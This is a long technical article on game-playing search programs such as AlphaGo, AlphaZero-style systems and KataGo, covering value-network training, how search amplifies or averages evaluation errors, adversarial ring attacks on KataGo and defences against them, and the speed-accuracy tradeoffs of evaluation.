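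### AlphaGo's value network, step by step

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network by regression on final game results. They first used complete games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server, which gave them 29.4 million positions from only about 160,000 games. Each game supplied around 184 positions, all labelled with the same result and each differing from the previous one by a single move. The network memorised the games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games it had not seen.

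To avoid this, DeepMind generated more than 30 million new games and kept one position from each. Two policy networks played the moves. The supervised network had learned to predict human moves and got 57% right. The reinforcement-learned network started as a copy of the supervised network and trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, until it won more than 80% of games against the supervised network.

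Each game had three phases:

1. The program drew a number $U$ at random between 1 and 450, and the supervised network played the first $U-1$ moves.
2. Move $U$ was a random legal move.
3. The reinforcement-learned network played both sides until the game ended.

Only the position right after the random move went into the data set, together with the game's final result. If $U$ was 100, the supervised network played 99 moves, the 100th was random, and the stored position was the one before move 101. The supervised and random moves made the positions more varied. The reinforcement-learned network chose every move after the stored position, so the result is still an unbiased sample of that network's policy value.

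Training took a week on 50 graphics processors and used 50 million batches of 32 positions, with each position appearing about 50 times. The error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. The gap between them had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.008, so the network was no longer memorising. The drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret because the second test set came from self-play games, which may have been easier to predict.

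The 2016 paper doesn't state the scale of these errors. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues divided squared errors by four, so figures from the two papers can't be compared directly. On that scale, an evaluator that always output 0 would have an error of 0.25. The 2016 network's error of 0.37 would be worse than that, which suggests that the 2016 paper used a different scale.

Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* that keeping one position per game became common in self-play training. However, Plaat writes that AlphaGo Zero sampled from every position of its recent self-play games.

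### One evaluation against 100 rollouts

Silver and colleagues compared the value network's accuracy with that of rollouts on positions from human expert games. For each position, they ran the value network once and averaged the results of 100 rollouts with each of four policies: uniformly random moves, AlphaGo's fast rollout policy, the supervised network and the reinforcement-learned network. They measured the squared difference between each estimate and the game's actual result, and plotted it against the number of moves already played.

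The value network was more accurate than rollouts with the fast policy at every stage of the game. It came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the reinforcement-learned network while using 15,000 times less computation.

More rollouts would hardly have improved the fast policy's estimates. With results of ±1, the noise in an average of 100 rollouts adds at most 0.01 to the squared error, so almost all of the policy's disadvantage was bias. The near tie between the network and the reinforcement-learned rollouts also makes sense, because those rollouts estimate the same policy value that the network had learned to predict.

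The comparison scored each estimator against the results of games between human players, which can differ from the results under perfect play. An estimator therefore does best by predicting how strong humans would finish the game, and a perfect oracle would lose points for answering +1 when no human could find the win. The test still shows that the network predicted the results of real games better than fast rollouts did, but it doesn't measure how far either was from $v^*$.

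### Where the remaining error comes from

Part of that distance comes from the training target. A network trained on final results learns $v^p$, so if one side keeps failing to punish a mistake, the network learns to rate the mistake as harmless. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how often this happens by training AlphaZero-style programs to play Connect Four and Chomp, which a solver can evaluate exactly. In Chomp, players take turns removing blocks of squares from a rectangle, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses.

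The finished program played 60 games of Connect Four against itself. The player to move was in a theoretically lost position 814 times and went on to win from 117 of those positions, or 14%. On two Chomp boards, the counts were 15 of 487 and 21 of 484. Regression on these games would label those 153 lost positions as wins. For Connect Four, the true share of lost positions with misleading labels is at least 14%, because the count leaves out those that ended in a draw.

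Better play doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. Kong and colleagues also trained a version that learned to choose moves partly from the solver. In Connect Four, it chose an optimal move 85% of the time, up from 79%, but it won from 17% of the positions it should have lost with optimal play by both sides.

AlphaGo played better when its value network was trained on games finished by the stronger, reinforcement-learned policy than when it was trained on games finished by the supervised policy. In the rollout experiments on small boards, by contrast, better players often gave worse estimates. One possible reason for the difference is that the variety in AlphaGo's training positions came from the first two phases of each game, so it didn't depend on the stronger policy.

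Even when trained on the right target, a network of fixed size can only approximate it. The 2016 results don't show how large this approximation error is, because the measured error also includes unavoidable noise in the game results. Indirect evidence suggests that AlphaGo's networks hadn't learned everything they could have. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning or which moves are good, yet the networks' outputs changed with the orientation. For a larger version of the policy network, averaging over all eight orientations raised the share of expert moves it predicted from 55.9% to 57.0%. In matches, AlphaGo chose one orientation at random for each evaluation, and the averaging happened in the search.

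The amount of data also matters, and it is better measured in games than in positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that a self-play game supplies a new target for the policy at every move but only one independent result for the value, which can slow the value network's learning. Limited data probably added little error in the case of AlphaGo's final data set of 30 million positions. If training found nearly the best weights for those positions, more data of the same kind could have lowered the test error by at most about 0.008, the gap between training and test error.

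Another remedy is to get more information out of each game. In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) rebuilt AlphaGo's training procedure with 30 million self-play games, but played every game until the owner of each point on the board was clear. In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Their network had 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5, and it also predicted who would own each point on the board. If Black finished 7 points ahead on the board, the game counted as a Black win for every komi below 7 and a loss for every komi above it. Narrow and large wins therefore gave different training targets, whereas AlphaGo's network was trained only on who won. The new network's error was generally lower than a single-output network's, and a program using it won 67.6% of games against one using the single-output version.

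Another reason Wu and colleagues trained for several komi values is that test positions can differ from training positions. AlphaGo's network had learned only from games with a komi of 7.5. Other programs with similar networks also played under rules with a komi of 6.5, where the one-point difference occasionally decides the game. According to Wu and colleagues, this happened when the program DeepZenGo lost to the professional Mi Yuting. AlphaGo's network didn't receive the komi as input, so more training at 7.5 would not have corrected the error.

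Unfamiliar positions lead to errors even when the rules stay the same. In the Connect Four experiments by Kong and colleagues, the ordinary AlphaZero-style program chose an optimal move 79% of the time in its own games but in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves. The solver-assisted version played perfectly in all 60 of its games on the larger Chomp board, yet chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. These samples are small, and the tests checked moves rather than evaluations. Still, they show that a program can be unreliable outside the positions it usually reaches, even if it plays those perfectly. This matters because a search visits many positions that neither player would allow in a real game.

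All of these errors repeat whenever the search evaluates the same input, and similar positions are likely to get similar wrong values. Averaging over orientations removes only the part of the error that changes with the orientation. A rollout policy's bias is just as persistent, but a batch of rollouts shows how much the results vary. A value network outputs a single number without that information, so +0.3 may mean that the game is close or that the network has incorrectly evaluated a position that is already decided.

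### Training towards perfect play

If part of the error comes from learning $v^p$, a natural alternative is to aim at $v^*$ directly. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tried this with a simple method. With values measured again from the side of the player to move, their target for a position $s$ is

$$y(s) = \max_a\left[-v_\theta(f(s,a))\right]$$

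where $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$, and the real result replaces the network's output for moves that end the game. This is the recursion that defines $v^*$, with the network's estimates in place of the true values. Like TD, it learns from the evaluator's own later outputs, but it uses the best available move instead of the one actually played. The program can therefore explore by playing random moves, 30% of the time in the main experiments, without those moves dragging down the targets.

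None of the 20 training runs on either of the two main games diverged, although there was good reason to expect failure. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to select overestimated ones, and methods that combine neural networks, self-generated targets and exploratory play sometimes diverge. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may help, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier, so the errors may partly cancel instead of building up. They did not test this hypothesis.

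The main games were Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board, both small enough for exact solvers. The comparison program was their own version of AlphaZero, which learned from final game results and used between 32 and 512 simulations per move. Both methods trained on the same number of positions, with the same number of weight updates and the same network apart from AlphaZero's extra policy output. The new method's values were more accurate in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations.

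The new program chose a move by evaluating the position after each legal move and taking the best, which required at most 7 network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. Against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, it was slightly weaker in Connect Four, scoring −0.09, and clearly stronger in Hex, scoring +0.38, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game).

The accuracy test measured error against $v^*$, but AlphaZero's network had learned to predict the results of its own imperfect and partly exploratory games, so some of its error comes from its training target. The main test positions also came from random play, which probably resembles the new method's training games more than AlphaZero's.

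A second experiment is more convincing because it measured how the values affected play. Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's search and policy network but replaced its values with those from the new method. This program made fewer errors against a perfect opponent in both games, at every search budget they tested. The same replacement strengthened MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program, in Othello and 9×9 Go with 200 simulations per move.

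Without search, the new method lost to MiniZero in both larger games, so better values didn't make up for looking only one move ahead. Boige and colleagues have not tested it on chess or full-sized Go.

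## Does deeper search correct evaluation errors or amplify them?

The search combines each leaf estimate with many others before choosing a move. This can reduce or amplify the estimate's error, depending on how the search combines the estimates and whether neighbouring leaves have independent errors.

### Averaging removes noise but not shared errors

Suppose a program has to choose between moves A and B. After either move, the opponent has only one reply, and the program then has four moves, each leading to a different leaf position. Every leaf below A has a true value of +0.3 for the program, and every leaf below B has a true value of +0.1, so A is the better move.

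| Move and type of error | True value | Leaf estimates | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent errors | +0.3 | +0.6, −0.1, +0.5, 0 | +0.25 | +0.6 |
| B, independent errors | +0.1 | +0.5, −0.1, −0.2, +0.3 | +0.125 | +0.5 |
| B, shared error | +0.1 | +0.4, +0.4, +0.4, +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

With independent errors, single leaves are off by as much as 0.4, but the averages are off by 0.05 at most and A stays ahead. In the last row, the evaluator overrates every leaf below B by 0.3, perhaps because all four contain the same misevaluated group of stones. The average is then also off by 0.3, so B wrongly overtakes A, and averaging over more leaves that contain that group would not reduce the error.

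Most real errors are partly shared. If each leaf error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average over $n$ leaves has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.25$, the standard deviation falls from 0.4 for one leaf to about 0.2 for 100 leaves, and barely falls after that.

This explains why MCTS can work with one rollout per leaf. A single result is almost pure noise, but the noise is independent at each leaf, so averaging over 10,000 leaves reduces it to about 0.01. Averaging doesn't remove the rollout policy's bias, because the leaves share it. This is how Fuego could still estimate a 60% chance of winning a lost game after three million simulations.

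### A maximum favours overrated positions

Minimax search uses the best leaf value instead of the average. In the table, the maximum overstates A by 0.3 and B by 0.4, even though the independent errors nearly cancel on average.

This effect is easy to calculate when all the moves are equally good. Suppose $k$ moves are each worth 0, and the evaluator adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The highest estimate then averages $0.56\sigma$ for two moves, $1.54\sigma$ for ten and $2.51\sigma$ for a hundred. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and ten moves, a level position looks like +0.31 on average, or a 65% chance of winning.

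The opponent's turn one level up partly offsets this, because taking the minimum tends to select underrated positions. If the opponent can choose among ten positions that each have an expected value of +0.31, the expected minimum is about +0.14.

Overrating a move does no harm when all the moves are equally good, but it can make the program choose a worse move over a better one. If one of the ten moves is worth +0.2 and the other nine are worth 0, the program picks the best move only about a third of the time.

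The value MCTS gives a position is somewhere between an average and a maximum. MCTS averages the leaf estimates, but it runs more simulations on moves that look good, so overrated positions get extra weight. Those extra simulations also evaluate the positions that follow, and if the error was confined to one position, the new estimates pull the average back down.

Programs can also guard against overestimating a move when they choose which one to play. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) describes Unbounded Minimax, a search that uses a learned evaluator, backs up maxima instead of averages, and repeatedly extends whichever line of play currently looks best. Its "safe" version plays the move it selected most often during the search, even if another move has a higher value at the end. AlphaGo likewise plays its most visited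 move. Unbounded Minimax is the core of Athénan, which won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad in six years, so a program can back up maxima and still play well.

### What the lookahead bound guarantees

The standard guarantee for lookahead comes from decision problems with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its size. Suppose the evaluator is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and the program searches $h$ steps ahead before every move. Compared with perfect play, it loses at most

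$$\frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $h$ steps of lookahead, discounting shrinks a leaf error of $\varepsilon$ to at most $\gamma^h\varepsilon$ at the root. The search can undervalue the best move by that amount and overvalue a worse move by the same amount, so one decision loses at most $2\gamma^h\varepsilon$ in value. The program can lose this much at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most $2\gamma^h\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 1.8 for one step of lookahead, 0.70 for ten and 0.24 for twenty.

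All of the improvement with depth comes from the discount. Go and chess have no discount, since a win counts the same whenever it comes. With $\gamma = 1$, taking maxima and minima neither increases nor reduces the largest error. At any search depth, the chosen move can be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one.

This bound gives very little information in a game without draws. Optimal values are +1 or −1, so if $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the evaluator always has the right sign and a one-move search plays perfectly. If the evaluator is off by 1 or more in even one position, the bound allows a loss of 2, which is the difference between winning and losing. Whether search helps a real program therefore depends on how the evaluator's errors are spread over the tree, which a worst-case bound doesn't take into account.

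### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Around 1980, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

It appears in a simple invented game. Every position has ten legal moves. In a won position exactly one of them keeps the win, and in a lost position all ten lose. The evaluator only answers "won" or "lost", and it is wrong 10% of the time, independently at every leaf. The error rates after a full minimax search follow from these numbers:

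| Moves searched ahead | Lost positions judged won | Won positions judged lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 65% | 4% |
| 2 | 33% | 46% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 98.6% |

A lost position looks won if the evaluator misjudges any one of its ten moves, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$. These errors compound with depth, so at depth 3 the search judges almost every position to be won for the player to move, and at depth 4 almost every position to be lost. The result then depends on the depth of the search and hardly at all on the position.

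The decline is slower when more moves keep the win. If five of the ten moves do, a four-move search misclassifies 18% of won positions and almost no lost ones.

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) that MCTS can have the same problem. Their games have an adjustable "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. At a critical rate of 1, every won position has only one winning move, as in the table above.

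They proved that in such games MCTS with the UCT rule can get worse with more search even if every leaf value is exactly right. With ten moves per position, for example, all the positions one move after a winning move are won for the program, compared with 90% after a losing move. The shares are 10% and 9% one move deeper, and 91% and 90.9% one move after that. The gap shrinks tenfold with each move, so a search that explores evenly and averages the results can no longer distinguish the two moves.

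The proof applies only when the exploration constant is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations. For 100 simulations, that is over 300, while the textbook value is about 1.4. But Nguyen and Ramanujan also found the effect in experiments with much smaller constants. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games, each 50 moves deep, and ran between 10 and 100,000 simulations. They drew the leaf estimates at random, following the distribution of scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

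At a critical rate of 1, more simulations made decisions worse at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many legal moves and searches that explored a lot. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Ordinary minimax search had a similar problem in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

To see how realistic such games are, they measured critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches to decide which positions were won. Between 40% and 50% of the sampled positions had a critical rate above 0.9. That figure is probably too high, because they counted every positive score as a win and every negative score as a loss, although many of those positions are draws.

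Chess programs nevertheless get stronger with deeper search. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, which found that pathology is worst when positions have many legal moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated true values, and when the evaluator can output only a few numbers. Pathology is uncommon in real games because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. A player who is far ahead usually has several winning moves, so misjudging one of them matters less. A deep search also reaches some finished games, where the result is exact. Some chess endgames and variants of the board game Kalah are still pathological.

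MCTS programs for Go also benefit greatly from search in normal play. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains through AlphaZero-style self-play and evaluates leaves with a network alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that searching with 8 simulations per move makes KataGo about 325 Elo stronger than its network without search, and 512 simulations make it about 1,760 Elo stronger. KataGo's policy network also keeps the search from exploring evenly, as the pathology proof assumed it would.

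Similarity between neighbouring positions protects the search from independent errors, but it also means that a learned evaluator tends to make the same mistake at all of them.

### Lee Sedol's fourth game and the ladder

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol, in the fourth game of their 2016 match, came from a mistake that its search didn't correct in time. Lee's 78th move was a wedge in the centre of the board, to which AlphaGo's policy network had given a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and that the estimate collapsed only at about move 87. The low prior probably contributed to the mistake, because the search spends few simulations on replies that the policy network gives a low probability.

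Ladders are a more basic weakness. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a few stones, and the other has only one way to escape each time. The chase runs diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, and ends in a capture at the edge unless the escaping player has a stone in its path. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the fight. Beginners learn about ladders early, but Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training.

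According to Wang and colleagues, many Go programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move, although a ladder has almost no branches and should be easy to search. KataGo avoids the problem with a hand-written ladder reader that feeds its results into the network.

### Attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses systematically by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies, but it played by the normal rules and had no access to the network's weights.

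The first attack got KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while its opponent still had stones in areas KataGo had surrounded, and under the computer scoring rules it had trained on, those areas didn't count as its territory. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. After its last move, the network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, when the true chance was about 1%.

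A little search corrected this error. With 8 simulations per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the basic version of the attack, and with 32 or more, the attack stopped working. The end of the game was two passes away, so even a small search tree reached the exact result.

Wang and colleagues then blocked the premature pass with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which lets KataGo surround a small group with a closed ring of stones and then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo's value estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring. A human beginner could often save the stones. The attacker plays at about 17 kyu, a novice level, and loses to amateurs.

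More search helped much less against this attack. The attacker won every game when KataGo used no search and 97% of games when it used 4,096 simulations per move. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at one million simulations per move and 72% of 50 at ten million. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Another test used ten positions from games KataGo lost, in which it still had a winning move. KataGo had missed the move in all ten with 1,600 simulations, but it found a winning move in eight of the ten with 500,000. In five positions from games against a stronger version of the attacker, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

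That stronger attacker had trained against KataGo with more search, and it set its traps further ahead. The decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture on average in games against versions with less search, and 8.4 moves before it in games against KataGo with ten million simulations.

Every leaf below such a position still contains the ring, so the network overrates nearly all of them for the same reason, and the search does not reveal that any move is urgent. Only a line that reaches the capture provides evidence of the danger. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the ring itself misleads the network by swapping the colour of one or two stones. This broke the ring without changing the status of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

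KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the error comes from how the network counts a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. The network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone, so in a ring-shaped group the information could travel all the way around and the network could count the same liberties again. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu was over 70% confident that this was roughly the explanation. He estimated that this way of counting would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so normal training would do little to replace it with a better method.

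Other programs share the weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both far stronger than any human. One member of Wang's team, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

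In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original attacker almost never won. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was a nine-round contest in which they alternately trained an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defence:

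| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate (simulations per move) |
|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% (65,536) |
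| Vision transformer | 78% (65,536) |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. Each program faced a different attacker with a different amount of training, so the rows are not a ranking of the defences. For example, the May 2024 version of KataGo isn't necessarily easier to beat than the December 2023 version.

All the attacks in the table rely on rings, though the size and shape of the ring and the stones inside it vary. These differences hardly matter to a human, but a network that had learned to handle one kind often failed on the next. Training against a known attack took little computation, but in the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many the defender could learn from.

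The vision transformer result counts against Wu's explanation, because it shows that the problem also affects networks that are not convolutional. The shortage of training examples remains a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since such positions rarely arise when a program is trained only against its own style of play.

Another attack works without a ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which lets a dead group come back to life. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but it was less effective with more simulations. A separate new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations and only 4% at 4,096. More search therefore helps defend against some of these errors but doesn't remove the weakness.

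No measured win rates from 2025 or 2026 appear to be available to update these figures. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that deliberately chaotic play can now beat the best Go programs, even with a nine-stone handicap in the program's favour, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The article presents this as a way to beat AlphaGo but gives no win rates, so it is only weak evidence that current programs still have this weakness.

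### Would rollouts have caught these errors?

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. trained their attackers only against programs that evaluate leaves with a network, so their results don't answer this directly.

Rollouts should help somewhat because they apply the rules of Go, so they can't count the same liberty twice. If the ring runs out of liberties during a rollout, its stones come off the board, and the final score includes the loss. Even a weak rollout policy would probably capture the ring in some games, which would pull the estimate down from 99%.

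But a rollout policy also has to find the right moves. Fuego's rollouts often killed safe groups and misjudged capturing races, and a ring under attack is a capturing race. Ladders are difficult for the same reason, because a rollout has to play dozens of forced moves correctly in a row, although a policy with strict rules for capturing and escaping could do that more often.

A stronger policy might not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black can force a win by answering every threat White makes to separate Black's groups. The strategy is simple, but one missed reply loses the game. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Averaging those results would give the position a value of +0.2, which has the correct sign but is far below the true value of +1.

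AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol is the clearest real example of a program missing a decisive error despite using both rollouts and a value network, as that version did. The error came at move 79. One game isn't enough to judge how often rollouts would help.

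## What does each evaluation cost, and when is the slower one worth it?

A program has limited time for each move, so the longer it spends evaluating each leaf position, the fewer it can examine. A slower evaluation is worth using only if its extra accuracy makes up for examining fewer positions.

### AlphaGo's timings

AlphaGo's fast rollout policy chose a move in 2 microseconds, while its policy network took 3 milliseconds, or 1,500 times as long, according to Silver and colleagues. The 3-millisecond figure is approximate, since a table in the same paper lists 2.8 milliseconds for a smaller network and 4.8 for the size AlphaGo used in matches. The rollout policy was quick because it only added up learned weights for a few simple features, mostly small patterns of stones near the candidate move and the previous move. The network predicted 57% of expert moves, and the rollout policy predicted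 24%.

One processor thread played about 1,000 rollouts per second from an empty board, or one per millisecond. At 2 microseconds a move, that allows about 500 moves per rollout, which is plausible for games that continue until the board's 361 points are almost full, since captures make room for extra moves. Rollouts from later positions are shorter and take less time.

The paper doesn't give a separate time for the value network, but its design is nearly the same as the policy network's, so each call probably also took about 3 milliseconds. That is about as long as three full-length rollouts on one thread.

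Silver and colleagues don't show how they calculated the value network's 15,000-fold saving over rollouts by the reinforcement-learned network, but a likely reconstruction uses three numbers from the paper. They averaged 100 rollouts per position, a game of Go lasts about 150 moves, and each move takes one network call:

$$100 \times 150 \times 1 = 15{,}000$$

The value network evaluates a leaf position in one call, which takes 3 milliseconds. Rollouts by a strong network would need 15,000 calls, or 45 seconds at the same speed. The ratio must vary, because a rollout from late in the game has fewer moves left to play. The saving applies only to rollouts by a strong network, which were far too slow for a real search anyway. A hundred of AlphaGo's fast rollouts took about 0.1 seconds on one thread, so the value network was about 30 times faster than those, and more accurate.

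### How many rollouts is one evaluation worth?

The error formula for rollouts gives a break-even point. Suppose a position is worth +0.35 and its value under the rollout policy is $v^p = 0.2$, so the bias is 0.15. (In Go the optimal value is always +1 or −1, so +0.35 stands here for the average result under strong play.) The average of $n$ rollouts then has a mean squared error of

$$0.15^2 + \frac{1 - 0.2^2}{n} = 0.0225 + \frac{0.96}{n}$$

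A learned evaluator with a root-mean-square error of $e$ has a mean squared error of $e^2$. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{0.96}{e^2 - 0.0225}$$

| Evaluator's error $e$ | Rollouts needed to match it | Time on one thread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 ms |
| 0.3 | 14 | 14 ms |
| 0.2 | 55 | 55 ms |
| 0.16 | 310 | 310 ms |
| 0.15 or less | no number is enough | – |

At one millisecond per rollout, matching an evaluator with an error of 0.2 takes about 55 rollouts, or 18 times as long as a 3-millisecond network call. In those 3 milliseconds, one thread can play only three rollouts, and their average has an error of about 0.59. If only the accuracy of this one leaf's evaluation matters, a network with an error below 0.59 is the better use of that time.

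But a search averages over many leaves, and this can change which method is more accurate. After a few thousand rollouts, the error in their average is little more than their bias of 0.15. If the network's error of 0.2 is the same at every leaf, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the rollouts become more accurate once the search has averaged more than 55 of them. If the network's errors at different leaves have a correlation of only 0.25, the error in their average falls towards 0.1 and the network stays more accurate. In a long search, the comparison therefore depends mostly on how much of each method's error the leaves share.

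### A better network can lose games

AlphaGo's policy network is a clear example of how much a slow network can cost. Silver and colleagues tested several versions against the one AlphaGo used in matches. They varied the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, and the number of board orientations over which they averaged the output. Each version played twice, first choosing moves directly and then as part of AlphaGo's full search:

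| Filters | Orientations averaged | Time per call | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 (match version) | 1 | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 1 | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 | 2 | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 256 | 4 | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 256 | 8 | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Averaging the largest network's output over eight board orientations raised its win rate without search from 67% to 69%, but cut its win rate with search from 55% to 5%. A 5% win rate corresponds to a deficit of about 510 Elo. The smallest network lost most of its games without search but was competitive with search because it was fast.

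The search slowed down because it needed the policy network's output for each position it added to the tree. The visit threshold for adding a position was normally 40, but AlphaGo adjusted it so that positions reached the policy network no faster than the network could process them. With a slower network, the search therefore added fewer positions to the tree.

Averaging was also a poor use of time here because the search already averaged over random orientations. A slower network that added new information might have done better. The 256-filter network with one orientation took 48% longer than the match version and still scored 55%, although the paper gives no margin of error for that figure.

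### Processors and graphics chips

AlphaGo ran its rollouts on ordinary processors (CPUs) and its neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs), so a millisecond of rollouts wasn't interchangeable with a millisecond of network time, and the break-even calculation doesn't account for this. GPUs are good at the large, regular multiplications in a neural network, while CPUs are better suited to rollouts, which consist of many small steps that each depend on the last. AlphaGo played rollouts while it waited for the networks, so dropping the rollouts would have left CPUs idle without making the networks any faster.

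The single-machine version had 40 search threads, 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, 6 of which ran the value network. At 3 milliseconds a call, those six chips could evaluate about 2,000 positions per second, while the 40 threads could play up to 40,000 rollouts per second, or roughly 20 for each value-network call. With the numbers from the break-even example, 20 rollouts have an error of about 0.27. A network on this machine would need an error below 0.27 to give the better estimate, instead of the 0.59 that was enough against a single thread. AlphaGo played best when it used both rollouts and the value network.

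The two methods still competed for some resources. Besides running rollouts, the processor threads had to move through the search tree and choose positions for the networks to evaluate. The same hardware budget can also buy either more processors or more graphics chips. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks.

Silver and colleagues measured how AlphaGo's strength depended on the number of graphics chips, with 40 threads, 48 processors and 2 seconds per move:

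| Graphics chips | Elo rating | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 2,890 | 40 |

With one chip, AlphaGo could make fewer than 700 network calls per move, at 3 milliseconds each, split between the policy and value networks. Adding a second chip helped a lot, but going from four to eight made little difference. The eight-chip version won 57% of its games against the four-chip version, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 70%.

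Using a network that takes twice as long to evaluate a position has about the same effect as removing half the chips. This would have lowered AlphaGo's rating by about 40 Elo on the eight-chip machine, where even a modest gain in accuracy could have made up for the loss, but by more than 500 Elo on a two-chip machine.

More search threads also raised AlphaGo's rating. On a single machine with eight graphics chips, it rose from 2,203 Elo with one thread to 2,665 with eight and 2,890 with 40. A version spread over many machines used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, 22 times as many graphics chips as the single machine, and reached 3,140, a gain of 250 Elo.

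### Batching and waiting

A network's speed depends on both how long one evaluation takes and how many evaluations the hardware can complete per second. Programs often send a graphics chip many positions in a batch, because a single position may leave much of the chip unused. Batching can increase the number of evaluations per second, but the search has to collect the positions first and then wait for the whole batch to finish.

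AlphaGo evaluated one position at a time to keep the wait for each result short. Batching might not have saved much time anyway. Silver and colleagues processed eight orientations of a board as one batch in 55.3 milliseconds, almost exactly eight times as long as one orientation took.

Batching within a single search also affects which leaves the program chooses. In MCTS, each result helps decide where the next simulation goes, so a program that collects 16 leaves before evaluating any of them chooses most of them using outdated information. Without some correction, it might pick the same leaf 16 times. AlphaGo ran its simulations in parallel and avoided this by temporarily recording three extra losses for each move on a path a thread was exploring. This "virtual loss" steered other threads toward other paths until the real result arrived.

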